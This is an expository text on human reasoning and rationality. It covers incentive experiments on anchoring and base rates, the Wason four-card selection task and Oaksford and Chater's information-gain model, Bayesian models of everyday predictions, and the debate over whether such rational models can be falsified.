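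In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) raised the stakes a hundredfold. They recruited 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget could fund very large incentives. Each student first answered two questions on one bias for no bonus. The researchers then randomly assigned sessions to a standard bonus of $1.30 or a high bonus of $130 for correctly answering a question on a different bias. The median student's monthly income was about $120.

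For the anchoring questions, each student used a phone number and year of birth to calculate a number, which came out at about 20 or about 80. The student then said whether, for example, light takes more or less than that many minutes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and gave an estimate. Other students worked on base-rate problems, such as the mammogram question, presented either as percentages or as counts with a diagram. The remaining tasks were a logic puzzle with four cards and two questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 more than the ball, and the student has to find the price of the ball. Most people first think of 10, but the answer is 5.

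| Task | Extra time with the high bonus | Correct, standard bonus | Correct, high bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, in percentages | 47% | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, in counts with a diagram | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| Four-card puzzle, abstract | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| Four-card puzzle, about drinking ages | 28% | 59% | 62% |

Students worked about 39% longer overall for the high bonus, but only their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test improved by more than chance could easily explain. On the anchoring questions they took 24% longer and anchored about as much. Raising the anchor by 10 points raised the average estimate by 4.9 points with the standard bonus and 5.1 with the high one. The margin of error is consistent with a fall to about 3.5 points, but not with the near disappearance that the simple example predicts. Students spent almost the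 same amount of time with the standard bonus as with no bonus.

The researchers had asked 68 experimental economists and students of the subject to predict the results. On average, these forecasters expected the standard bonus to improve performance by about 25% and the high bonus to improve it by another 25%.

Enke and colleagues conclude from their experiment that rational use of limited time does not explain anchoring. For anchoring itself, that conclusion goes too far. The full model predicts that incentives will hardly help when people are given an anchor on an unfamiliar question, and few students know how long sunlight takes to reach Jupiter. Students may have taken more adjustment steps without improving their estimates. But the prediction that incentives hardly help is hard to distinguish from that of any theory in which effort doesn't matter. Questions where people know whether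 the answer is above or below the anchor provide a sharper test, and on those Simmons and colleagues found that incentives had a much smaller effect than the model predicted.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also reports smaller effects in studies that offered incentives or tried to reduce the bias. Those studies also differ from the rest in other ways, so the Nairobi experiment, which assigned the size of the bonus at random, is better evidence of how money affects anchoring.

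The results for base rates are stronger evidence against the idea that people make these errors to save effort. Presenting the problem in counts with a diagram more than doubled the success rate at the standard bonus, from 11% to 25%, while multiplying the bonus by 100 did not improve performance on the version in percentages. Most of these students lacked a way to set up the problem rather than a reason to think harder. Across tasks, an extra minute of work was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Students were also fairly sure of their wrong answers. They rated their confidence on the base-rate problems at 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 7, and higher stakes barely changed it. People who believe their answer is already right see no reason to check it, even for a large prize.

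A defender of resource rationality could correctly reply that never having learned a method is also a limit on the mind, but no payment can remove that limit within an hour. An account that relies on it no longer predicts that people will make fewer errors when errors are penalised more heavily. That prediction made it possible to test whether people make errors because they are saving time.

### Choosing the cost, and the cost of choosing

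Nobody can observe the penalty for the time and effort of a mental step, so a researcher can choose one that makes almost any error look optimal. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) describes a method in which researchers revise their assumptions when the predictions fail, as they do in Anderson's rational analysis. The objection is pressing because the assumptions in this method include the penalty.

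Researchers can adjust the anchoring model's parameters widely to fit results. To match the effect of remembering eight letters, the penalty for a step relative to an error had to rise about 1,500 times, from 0.003% to 4.58%. To fit the study by Simmons and colleagues, incentives had to increase the number of steps from 5 to 1,000. Neither figure is believable as a measurement of effort.

The model's proponents reply that a few large steps and many small ones can produce the same adjustment, so the fitted numbers mean little individually, and that the direction of each effect follows from the model's structure. This is a fair defence of the claim that distraction increases anchoring, but not of the claim that people adjust by the best amount, which depends on the size of the cost.

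Experimenters can meet the objection by setting the penalties for time and error themselves. In companion experiments, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) controlled what participants knew and varied the two penalties separately. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was high and more when the penalty for error was high, whether they had generated the anchor themselves or received it. The researchers concluded that the trade-off between speed and accuracy was close to optimal. This supports the model in cases where people know the penalties and have a good use for extra time. It can't show how much a second of thought is worth to someone answering an ordinary question with no set penalties.

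Another objection is that deciding how long to think also takes thought, a regress that Bhui and colleagues pointed out. In the worked example, the person would need the whole table to find that three steps were best, and building it takes longer than making the estimate.

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues called an artificial agent rational if it runs the program that makes the best use of its machine and the time available. The agent doesn't have to choose the program while it works. A person's habits could likewise come from evolution or long practice, which spreads the effort of finding them over thousands of decisions. This is why the anchoring model fixes the number of steps in advance.

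Always taking three steps needs no calculation. With the penalties in the example, it is the best choice when the anchor is 32 points away. Its penalty is only 3 points higher than the best choice's when the anchor is 8 points away, and 6 points higher when the anchor is 128 points away.

The reply stops the regress but weakens the theory's account of any single experiment. If habits suit the problems people usually meet, an answer in a laboratory may be far from the best answer to that question, and calling the habit rational requires evidence about the usual problems. An ingrained habit would also explain why stakes of a month's income had so little effect in Nairobi. But if habits respond that slowly to stakes, the effects of incentives in other anchoring experiments are weaker evidence that people weigh the effort of thinking.

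## Wason's four cards: failing at logic or seeking information?

The students in Nairobi did no better at a four-card puzzle when a correct answer was worth a month's income. The English psychologist Peter Wason devised this puzzle, called the selection task, in 1966. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter proposes the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants choose the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true or false.

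Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. The A may have an odd number on its back and the 7 may have a vowel, so logically people should turn those two. The K can't break the rule because the rule doesn't cover consonants, and the 2 can't because even numbers may also appear behind consonants. Psychologists write the rule as "if p, then q" and call the A the p card, the K not-p, the 2 q and the 7 not-q.

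Hardly anyone gives the logical answer, which is to choose p and not-q. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater's *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (1994) cites early experiments in which 4% of people chose those two cards, while 46% chose p and q and 33% chose p alone. In a 1969 study, Wason tried to lead people to the logical answer by discussing with them what might be on the backs of the cards, and finally by turning over the not-q card to reveal a p. Even then, only 42% ended by choosing p and not-q.

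The result seemed to show that people are bad at testing ideas. The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that evidence can refute a general law but never confirm it, so scientists should look only for evidence that could prove them wrong. By that standard, people who chose the q card made a mistake, because they were looking for cases that fit the rule instead of exceptions to it.

### Rules about what people must do

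Performance improves greatly when the rule concerns what people are allowed to do. In one version, the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 21, and each of the four cards shows a person's drink or age. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave this problem to 215 American students, and 143 correctly checked the beer drinker and the underage person. Only 17 of 214 solved a version in which the rule was about travel destinations and merely described the cards.

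Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because people also do well with strange rules if they know the reason for them. Leda Cosmides asked participants to imagine enforcing a tribal rule that men who eat cassava root must have a tattooed face. She told them that the root was an aphrodisiac reserved for married men, who had the tattoos. Cosmides concluded that evolution had equipped people to detect cheats, who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak thought that people learn general patterns of reasoning about permission from everyday life.

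*A cheater-detection module*, a critique of Cosmides's explanation, emphasises that the social versions also set a different task. Participants look for offenders and don't need to test whether the rule is true. A 16-year-old with a beer breaks the drinking law but doesn't make it untrue. Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug showed in 1992 that the cards people choose depend on whose interests they have in mind. One of their rules gave a day off to any employee who worked at the weekend. People taking the employee's side checked those who had worked and those who had got no day off. People taking the employer's side tended to check those who had not worked and those who had taken a day off, which are the two cards that, logically, they should leave alone.

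The idea of a specialised cheat detector faces another difficulty. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) gave 112 people 70 versions of the task. The participants solved problems about social exchange and precautions more often and faster than problems about arbitrary rules, but those with higher general intelligence did better on all three types.

### Choosing the most informative card

The social versions show that people can look for exceptions, but don't explain why they so rarely do so with Wason's cards. Following Anderson's method of rational analysis, Oaksford and Chater propose that people treat the task as a choice of evidence and pick the cards they expect to be most informative about whether p and q are connected.

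Oaksford and Chater illustrate the idea with the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick. Asking a tripe eater how they feel is worthwhile. Asking someone who feels sick what they ate is also useful, because the answer "tripe" would support the hypothesis. Asking someone who feels well what they ate could refute it, but few people eat tripe, so most would say they had eaten none.

To make this exact, Oaksford and Chater compare two hypotheses. On one, the rule holds and every p comes with a q. On the other, p and q are unconnected, so q is as common with p as without it. If P is the probability that the rule holds, the person's uncertainty, measured in bits, is

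uncertainty = −[P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)]

This is 1 when the two hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when the person is sure. The expected information gain from turning a card is the uncertainty now, minus the average uncertainty after seeing the other side:

expected gain = uncertainty now − Σ (probability of a result × uncertainty after that result)

Suppose that the hypotheses are equally likely at first, that p has a probability of 0.1, and that q has a probability of 0.2 overall. The model also assumes that q is equally common among cards without p whichever hypothesis is true, which fixes that share at 15.8%. In a pack of 1,000 cards, the person should then expect these numbers:

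| Type of card | If the rule holds | If p and q are unconnected |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | 100 | 16 |
| p and not-q | 0 | 84 |
| not-p and q | 142 | 142 |
| not-p and not-q | 758 | 758 |

Someone who turns the p card will certainly find a q if the rule holds, and has a 16% chance of finding one if it doesn't. Finding a q therefore raises confidence in the rule from 50% to 86%, and any other result refutes it. Turning the card reduces uncertainty from 1 bit to an average of 0.33 bits, an expected gain of 0.67 bits.

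The chance of finding a p behind the q card is 100/242, or 41%, if the rule holds and 10% if it doesn't. Finding a p raises confidence in the rule to 81%, while finding no p lowers it to 39%, so the expected information gain is 0.10 bits. The not-q card can refute the rule, but the chance of this is only 5%. Otherwise, it raises confidence only to 53%, so the expected gain is 0.05 bits. Turning the not-p card provides no information, since its other side is equally likely to be a q whether or not the rule holds.

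The next table compares these gains with the choices of 845 people in 34 abstract-rule experiments that Oaksford and Chater collected. The last column repeats the calculation with the probabilities of p and q both set to 0.5.

| Card | People who chose it | Gain when p = 0.1, q = 0.2 | Gain when both are 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 89% | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| q | 62% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| not-q | 25% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
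| not-p | 16% | 0 | 0 |

When p and q are uncommon, ranking the cards by information gain matches people's order of preference. When both are common, the logically correct cards, p and not-q, are the most informative. The model predicts only the order, and it does not explain why 62% of people choose the q card when it provides about a seventh as much information as the p card.

The match depends on the rarity assumption, which is that people treat the things named in a rule as uncommon. If the probability of q rises from 0.2 to 0.3 in the example, the gain from the q card falls to 0.046, below the not-q card's 0.052. Oaksford and Chater argue that the assumption fits the world because the properties in causal claims, such as eating tripe or feeling sick, are usually rare.

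Wason's rule doesn't fit this assumption. Vowels are 5 of the 26 letters, but half of all whole numbers are even. With those probabilities, the not-q card has an expected gain of 0.10 and the q card only 0.02. The model can explain the common answer only if people treat even numbers as rare out of habit. At most, then, it can show that the habit is sensible in everyday life, and people who rely on it here still choose a poor card.

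The assumption does help explain a result that Jonathan Evans and J. S. Lynch found in 1973. Under the rule that a card with an A on one side does *not* have a 2 on the other, people mostly choose the A and the 2, which happens to be logically correct. Evans explained this as matching bias, a tendency to pick whichever cards are mentioned in the rule. In Oaksford and Chater's model, "not a 2" covers many numbers and is therefore common, so the 2 is an informative card to check. Across rules with and without negations, the model's ranking of 16 kinds of card agreed closely with people's choices (a rank correlation of 0.92). Matching bias explains much of the same pattern more simply, but the bias disappears when the rule is about something realistic. In the model, this happens because people think of fewer alternatives.

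### Changing how common the cards are

If people look for informative cards, making p more common should change which cards they choose. Kris Kirby tested this in experiments published in 1994. Participants checked whether a computer had made mistakes when printing cards with a number on one side and a plus or minus sign on the other. The rule applied either to a single number, such as 0, or to nearly every number.

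| Probability of p | Chose p | Chose q | Chose not-q | Chose not-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 0.001, then 0.999 | 78%, then 55% | 60%, then 41% | 49%, then 73% | 29%, then 48% |
| Experiment 2: 0.01, then 0.90 | 91%, then 80% | 50%, then 56% | 40%, then 61% | 17%, then 38% |
| Experiment 3: 0.01, then 0.90 | 88%, then 78% | 39%, then 61% | 26%, then 39% | 11%, then 41% |
| Model's prediction | falls | falls | rises | changes little |

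The model correctly predicts that people will choose p less often and not-q more often. But its prediction for the q card fails in two of the three experiments, and it doesn't explain why so many more people turned the useless not-p card. The increase in not-q choices is the most reliable result, but it is weak evidence for information gain in particular, because Kirby had predicted it by assuming that people look only for violations. When the rule covers more numbers, a card with a minus sign is more likely to violate it. The results show that people take probabilities into account, but they don't show that people value evidence that could only support the rule.

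Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason had earlier tried a version with 30 shapes in two boxes, one holding 15 black shapes and the other 15 white. Participants tested the claim that all the triangles were black by asking to see shapes from either box. Every participant eventually asked for all 15 white shapes, and nobody asked for more than 9 black ones. Oaksford and Chater point out that half of the shapes were black, so black was not rare and the model favours choosing white ones. Yet nearly everyone started with black shapes and switched after seeing a few, although they had known the proportions from the start. That looks more like people realising how to find an exception than applying the right probabilities.

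Evans and David Over also questioned whether the model sets the right standard. They pointed out that if evidence moves someone's confidence from 25% to 75%, their uncertainty is unchanged, so the measured gain is zero even though they have learned a good deal. Oaksford and Chater replied in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996) that measuring how far beliefs move avoids the problem. This measure has the same average over the possible results as the original one.

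Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. The agreement is clearest when the rule covers only the four cards on the table, as Wason's instructions stated. Turning the A and the 7 then settles whether the rule is true, and turning the 2 adds nothing. For Oaksford and Chater's model to apply, participants must be treating the cards as samples from a larger pack. People often use rules that way outside the laboratory, but someone who does so in this task is answering a different question from the one the experimenter asked. *Optimal data selection*, Oaksford and Chater's 2003 review of the tests and criticisms, concludes that some version of their model is still the best account of the task.

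### Sixteen theories

By 2018 psychologists had proposed 16 theories of the selection task. In *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses*, Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2018) used the results of 228 experiments to eliminate as many of them as possible. They favoured Johnson-Laird's own theory, in which people think about a rule by imagining situations. Intuition brings to mind examples of the rule, which leads people to choose p and q, or p alone. Further thought may bring to mind an exception, which leads them to choose not-q.

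The comparison used three predictions of this theory. First, people should choose four combinations of cards more often than chance: p alone, p with q, p with not-q, and p with both q and not-q. Second, a person's choice of one card should depend on their choice of the others. Third, anything that draws attention to exceptions should produce more logical answers.

To test the second prediction, the researchers simulated each experiment 10,000 times, choosing every card independently at the rate at which real people chose it. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) reports that real choices were significantly more repetitive than the simulated ones in the 99 experiments with enough detail. The only rival that passed all three tests was the inference-guessing model from *The Abstract Selection Task* (Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder, 2007). The model assumes that some people reason from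 the rule and others guess each card separately.

The comparison rejected optimal data selection, among other theories. But Oaksford and Chater had already discussed the dependence between cards in 1994. They showed that people who choose p tend to choose q as well, and that the model predicts most of these links if people differ in how common they think p and q are. Their theory and Johnson-Laird's also address different questions. People might imagine examples of a rule because examples are usually the most informative things to look for. Johnson-Laird's theory would then describe the mental steps, and Oaksford and Chater's would explain why people take them.

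David Kellen and Christoph Klauer rejected the comparison. *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), an online post about the dispute, gives Kellen and Klauer's main objections. They doubted that some of the predictions could distinguish good theories from bad ones, and found that the winning model often failed to fit the data. The model is also "non-identifiable", meaning that different settings of its parameters produce the same predictions, so data cannot determine which settings are right. Ragni and Johnson-Laird replied that the inference-guessing model has ten adjustable parameters for only 16 possible combinations of cards, and can therefore fit almost anything. Kellen and Klauer answered that this reply rested on confusions, and the exchange ended without agreement.

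### Who chooses the logical cards?

If p and q were the best answer, more able people should choose it at least as often as others do. In 1971 the psychologist N. E. Wetherick, who defended the common answer, wrote that the task would deserve study if people who chose not-q were more intelligent, but that he had seen no evidence they were. Stanovich and West later found such evidence. On the problem about travel destinations, the 17 students who chose the logically correct cards averaged 1,270 on the SAT, the American university entrance test, while the 97 who chose p and q averaged 1,195. On the drinking rule, whose meaning nobody disputes, the gap between students who answered correctly and those who didn't was only 36 points.

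Stanovich and West based their argument on Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's idea that people who understand a sound principle better should be more willing to accept it. If psychologists had chosen the wrong norm, the students who reasoned best would have no reason to converge on it. David Moshman and Molly Geil's 1998 finding that people did better on the task when they discussed it in groups also supports this argument.

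This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks p and q is the right answer to the question as the experimenter meant it. The pattern also rules out random slips as the main cause of the error, since slips would not depend so much on ability. But it does not explain why the less logical answer is so common, and Stanovich and West accept that Oaksford and Chater's model predicts it well. They suggest that fast, automatic thinking uses context and prior knowledge in ways that suited our ancestors, while slower thinking can set the context aside when a person's own goals require it. On that view, high scorers are better at solving the problem exactly as stated, which the SAT also rewards.

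Despite the gap in scores, the logical answer is rare even among able students. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 40 of the 197 students who got the destination problem wrong scored above 1,270, and wrong answers outnumbered right ones by nearly five to one among all students who scored that high.

Test scores are also an unreliable guide to which norm is correct, though they are better evidence of how people interpret a question. Stanovich and West gave students a version of the Harvard question about a positive test for a rare disease, stating that the test detects every case and that the person tested had been chosen at random. Students who put the chance of disease above 90% had higher ability scores than those who put it below 10%, although the correct answer is 2%. Stanovich and West thought this might count against applying Bayes' rule to such problems. But most positive results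 would still be false alarms, whatever the students answered.

### From logic to probability

The selection task helped to start a wider change in the psychology of reasoning, in which many researchers replaced classical logic with probability as the standard. Chater and Oaksford (2021) wrote the chapter on this approach, *Bayesian rationality in the psychology of reasoning*, for *The Handbook of Rationality*. Its starting point is that everyday rules have exceptions. People believe that a car will start if they turn the key, and they don't abandon the belief because of one flat battery. In classical logic, a single exception makes a general rule false. On the probabilistic view, someone who asserts "if p, then q" means roughly that q is likely when p is true:

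P(if p, then q) = P(q given p)

Allowing exceptions further weakens the case for the logical cards. In the 1994 model, a true rule had no exceptions. If a true rule can fail one time in ten, then in the worked example the gain from the not-q card falls from 0.052 to 0.029, because finding a p behind it no longer refutes the rule. The gain from the q card falls only from 0.098 to 0.082.

Johnson-Laird and his colleagues agree that people reason about probabilities but doubt that this makes them rational. López-Astorga, Ragni and Johnson-Laird (2022) note that people with no training can work out, by counting the possibilities, that a fair die showing an even number has a one in three chance of showing a six. For events that happen only once, people have nothing to count, so they rely on evidence and heuristics such as resemblance. Their estimates may then break the rules of probability, as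 they do in the Linda problem. Judging people by probability instead of logic therefore excuses some answers to Wason's puzzle, but people also fail to meet that standard.

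## Predicting everyday quantities, and whether rational models can fit anything

Oaksford and Chater had to assume how common the things named in a rule are. For many everyday quantities the real distribution is on record, so researchers can calculate the best prediction and compare people's answers with it. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) did this in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* by asking people to predict a total from a single partial figure. For example, participants predicted the total takings of a film that had made $10 million so far, or the length of a poem whose fifth line was a friend's favourite.

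One group of 208 undergraduates predicted film takings, poem lengths, life spans and the lengths of pharaohs' reigns. Another 142 predicted the running times of films, the terms of members of the US House of Representatives, the baking times of cakes and the time a caller spends on hold. Each person made one prediction per topic, from one of five starting values. The researchers also asked both groups about marriages, but 52% answered that marriages last forever, so they left that topic out. They took the real distributions from public data, including the takings of 5,302 films, the lengths of 1,000 poems, 619 cake recipes and the reigns of 126 pharaohs.

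### Three shapes of prior

Let t be the partial figure and T the unknown total. The prior, P(T), is how common each total is. If a person is equally likely to come across something at any point in its course, the chance of meeting it at exactly t is 1/T for every total of at least t. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each total is then proportional to

P(T) × 1/T, for T ≥ t

Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the median of this probability distribution as the best prediction, the value that the true total is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The shape of the prior determines how this prediction depends on t.

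Film takings roughly follow a power law, in which most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums. Here P(T) is proportional to T^−γ, and a larger γ makes huge totals rarer. The chance that the total exceeds some value x works out at (t/x)^γ. Setting this to one half gives

prediction = t × 2^(1/γ)

For films γ is about 1.7, so the best prediction of a film's total takings is about 1.5 times its takings so far. A film that has made $40 million should end near $60 million, and one that has made $6 million should end near $9 million.

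The reigns of pharaohs follow an Erlang distribution, which rises to a peak and then falls away exponentially. P(T) is proportional to T × e^(−T/β), where β sets the typical length. The T cancels the 1/T, the chance that the reign exceeds x becomes e^(−(x − t)/β), and the median is

prediction = t + β × ln 2

With β at 9.34 years, the best prediction is that the pharaoh will rule for about 6.5 more years, whether the reign so far has lasted one year or 23.

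Life spans are roughly bell-shaped, with a mean of about 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. The median has no simple formula in this case, but a computer can find it. It is about 71 for a man of 18, 77 for a man of 61 and 91 for a man of 83. The prediction stays near the mean until the man approaches that age, and after that it is a little above his current age. It starts slightly below 75 because 18 years is a larger part of a short life than of a long one, so the 1/T term gives shorter lives more weight.

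Griffiths and Tenenbaum reported that people's median answers for life spans, running times, film takings, poems and terms in the House were indistinguishable from these ideal predictions. Answers about cake baking times were also close, although those times have an irregular distribution. The researchers had not adjusted the predictions to fit the answers. No single rule of thumb would do as well. The physicist J. Richard Gott had proposed a rule that amounts to doubling t when nothing is known about the quantity. Under that rule, an 18-year-old would die at 36 and an 83-year-old at 166.

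People's predictions of pharaohs' reigns had the right shape but were too high. Griffiths and Tenenbaum then asked 35 other students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, and the median answer was 30 years, about twice the true figure. This belief corresponds to a β of 17.9, so the model adds 12.4 years to the time already reigned instead of 6.5. For a pharaoh in his eleventh year, it predicts a reign of about 23 years, while the best prediction is 17.5. With this belief as the prior, the model matched people's predictions. The researchers suggest that people thought of modern monarchs and adjusted downwards too little.

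There was no agreed distribution for time on hold, so the researchers looked for the prior that best fitted people's answers. This was a power law with γ = 2.43, which implies that callers expect their remaining wait to be a third of the time they have already waited. The fitted prior may describe what people believe, but it can't show that their beliefs are accurate.

These people used priors well, while those who misread the mammogram problem seemed not to. The tasks differ in that the mammogram problem gives the prior as a percentage, while these questions rely on what people have learned over years of everyday experience about things like films, baking and how long people live.

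### A crowd in which everyone knows two cases

Each participant gave only one answer per topic, so the match with the ideal predictions held for the group and not for any one person. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei pointed this out in 2008 and offered a much simpler model. In their model, a person remembers only a few cases, such as the ages at which two grandparents died. To predict how long someone aged t will live, the person discards the ages below t and answers with the smallest one left. If none is left, the person adds a fixed percentage to t. Someone who remembers deaths at 40, 80 and 84 will predict 80 for a man of 50, and will add the fixed percentage to 85 for a man of 85.

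Any one such person predicts badly, but in this model the median prediction of a group can be accurate, because different people remember different cases and the spread of their memories reflects the real distribution. If everyone recalled two life spans drawn at random from the bell curve above, their median prediction for a man of 61 would be 73 or 74, not far from the ideal 77. With two remembered cases per person, the model fitted the 2006 results more closely than the Bayesian one did, though life spans needed a different percentage for guesses.

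Asking each person many questions does not easily settle the matter, because the model's predictions depend on which cases that person happens to remember. *The Wisdom of Individuals* (Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, 2009) avoided this problem with iterated learning, a procedure in which each answer generates the next question. Thirty-five people answered 20 questions on each of eight topics. If someone predicted that a film would last 120 minutes, the next question about running times described a film that had been running for a random time between 0 and 120 minutes.

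The two accounts predict very different results. Suppose someone remembers only deaths at 70 and 89. Asked when a man of 83 will die, this person says 89. The computer then picks the next age from below 89, and sooner or later it picks one below 70. The person answers 70, so every later age is also below 70 and the answer never changes. In the researchers' simulations, almost all such people reached a constant answer within ten questions, except on film takings, where about three quarters did.

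Griffiths and Michael Kalish had proved that if people choose each answer at random, with the probability their updated beliefs give it, then in the long run each total comes up with its prior probability, whatever the starting value. The proof depends on answers varying in this way. If a person always gave the median for film takings, each new answer would be a random fraction of the last one multiplied by 1.5, and the figures would tend to shrink towards zero.

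The answers did not settle on constants. In the last ten questions on film takings, predictions rose by an average of 0.86 for every extra unit in the starting value, and only one of the 35 people showed no rise. The figures for pharaohs and poems were 0.82 and 0.65, with three exceptions each. Life spans and running times are less informative, because a Bayesian's predictions are also nearly flat until the starting value approaches the mean. The long-run answers also resembled the real distributions. The Bayesian model came closer than the two-case model on four of the six topics analysed, but the two-case model was slightly better on poems and life spans.

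This rules out the idea that each person knows only two or three cases, but not the possibility that a person has a large store of cases and recalls a few new ones for every question. If the cases above t come to mind with a weight of 1/T, that person behaves like a Bayesian who draws one answer at random. Lewandowsky and colleagues accept that their experiment could not distinguish the two. People may therefore know a good deal but use little of it at a time, as in the sampling models of the Linda problem.

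### Can the data ever count against a Bayesian model?

The success of such models had also provoked wider criticism by 2011, when the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected to what they called Bayesian Fundamentalism, the attempt to explain behaviour from the environment and Bayes' rule alone, without considering how the mind works. They wanted modellers to measure environments and to connect their models with mental processes.

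The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made the sharpest version of this criticism in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*. They argue that a modeller can alter the prior, the likelihood and the value placed on each outcome until the model fits. Had the data come out differently, they suspect, someone would have built another model to show that people were optimal. They add that modellers rarely test their theories against simpler ones. This matters because any theory in which people are fairly good at a task will predict much the same behaviour.

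The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both at New York University, examined particular studies and found that one problem was the choice of tasks (Marcus and Davis 2013). In an experiment by Peter Battaglia and colleagues, people judged whether towers of blocks would fall. Their answers fitted a model in which people apply Newton's laws correctly but see the blocks' positions imprecisely. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to a beam with weights on either side, which depends on the same physics. The model predicted that people would always judge correctly which way the beam would tip. Yet children and many adults make mistakes, for instance by counting the weights and ignoring how far they are from the middle. If researchers mostly report tasks on which the models do well, people will look more rational than they are.

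Marcus and Davis also criticised the choice of assumptions, using the everyday predictions as their example. Using the 1/T term means assuming that a questioner is equally likely to mention any line of a poem. But in an online collection of favourite passages, people mostly chose first or last lines, and last lines about twice as often as first ones. Part of the apparent agreement between the model and people's answers was also guaranteed, because a poem must have at least 67 lines if someone has quoted its 67th. When Marcus and Davis plotted only the number of lines after the quoted one, the model had some predictive value, but people's answers differed visibly from its predictions.

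Films raise a similar difficulty because they earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* made $158 million in its first three days, so nobody ever heard that it had made $10 million so far. At any moment, most films in cinemas have already earned most of their final total. If a typical film has earned 80% of its total, one that has made $40 million so far should end up with about $50 million, and the people who matched the "optimal" prediction of $60 million were guessing too high.

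Even with the evidence and the prior fixed, a model needs a rule for turning beliefs into an answer. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman showed people a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and asked them to bet on which one a speaker meant by "blue". In their model, speakers choose words in proportion to how specific they are. Someone who means the circle says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. Someone who means the blue square says "blue" half the time, since "square" is no more specific. If the listener thinks both objects equally likely beforehand, the probability that "blue" means the square is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33), or 60%. If speakers always chose the most specific word, nobody would call the circle "blue", and the listener should be certain that "blue" meant the square. The proportional rule fitted people's bets far better, but Marcus and Davis point out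 that decision theory usually recommends the stricter one.

Oaksford and Chater explained people's errors on Wason's card task as right answers to a different question. Critics argue that such explanations don't show that people are optimal, because the mistake is then in understanding the question instead of in reasoning.

### The defence

In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) answered Bowers and Davis by distinguishing a model from a framework. A model is an account of one task that data can refute. A framework is a set of tools for building models, and researchers keep or drop it depending on whether the models are useful. They also count the germ theory of disease and natural selection as frameworks. They argue that other frameworks have just as many adjustable parts, and that Bayesian models only make theirs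 explicit. Simulated neural networks, for instance, require researchers to choose an architecture, a learning rule and training examples.

They also say that the aim is usually to explain why people behave as they do, not to prove them optimal. Comparing behaviour with an ideal solution helps to explain it, much as aerodynamics explains the shape of a wing without describing the bird's muscles. They accept that the work on everyday predictions was a rare exception, because it aimed to show that people were accurate. They agree that such a claim needs strict limits on its assumptions, and say that Griffiths and Tenenbaum met this requirement by taking the priors from real data.

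This answers only part of the criticism. The priors came from data, but the objection about films and poems concerns the 1/T term, which the researchers assumed. Bowers and Davis (2012) also observed in their reply that, in practice, modellers do treat a good fit as evidence of optimality.

Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015) replied to Marcus and Davis in *Relevant and Robust*. They stressed that "an optimal analysis is not the optimal analysis", so a task may have several, each with its own assumptions. They added that they had used the same rule for choosing words throughout their work on communication. In *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis conceded the point about communication but found no such consistency elsewhere. Some models pick the most probable answer, others choose answers in proportion to their probability, and the model of everyday predictions used the median.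 In a study of how infants reason about squeaky toys, the modellers had considered four hypotheses that a baby might hold. Marcus and Davis counted 43 that were about equally plausible, and more than 7,500 models that a theorist might have built from them.

Marcus and Davis are right that a good fit does not make the answers optimal when the modeller has chosen what "optimal" means. But their analysis of the everyday predictions covers only two topics, which limits its force. For life spans, the questionable term makes little difference. Among men who reach 18, the bell curve gives a median age at death of 75 without the 1/T term and 71 with it, and the gap narrows at later ages. The criticism also does not explain why the same students added a fixed amount for pharaohs, multiplied for films and stayed near the mean for life spans. That pattern is good evidence that people know how these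 quantities vary, even if some of their predictions could be better.

### What would make a rational model testable

The dispute over frameworks matters less than whether a given model could have failed. Frank (2013), himself a Bayesian modeller, notes that critics find claims of optimality unfalsifiable because modellers rarely specify the problem and the assumptions independently. When the predictions for pharaohs missed in the 2006 study, the researchers replaced the prior with one they got by asking other people a different question, and those answers could have contradicted them. But for time on hold they took the prior from the answers it was meant to explain, so the fit did not test the model. A good fit is also no test of the anchoring model when researchers adjust its penalty for each mental step to suit each experiment.

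Iterated learning was a harder test. The theorem about long-run answers existed before the experiment, the researchers could check the priors against records, and a rival model predicted something else. If people's answers had settled on constants, the Bayesian account would have failed. Griffiths and his co-authors cite this experiment in reply to the charge that nobody compares Bayesian models with alternatives. But the experiment tested people on topics where they had already done well, so it does not answer the complaint about the choice of tasks.

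To answer that complaint, a theory has to predict where people will do badly. Bhui and colleagues address the worry that researchers could explain everything as optimal. They propose studying the processes that would make behaviour good, from learning within a lifetime to evolution. Learning works well where feedback is prompt, complete and relevant, and badly where it is delayed, biased or missing. Researchers can check the quality of the feedback before measuring anyone's judgement, so they have a reason to expect errors that doesn't depend on having observed them.

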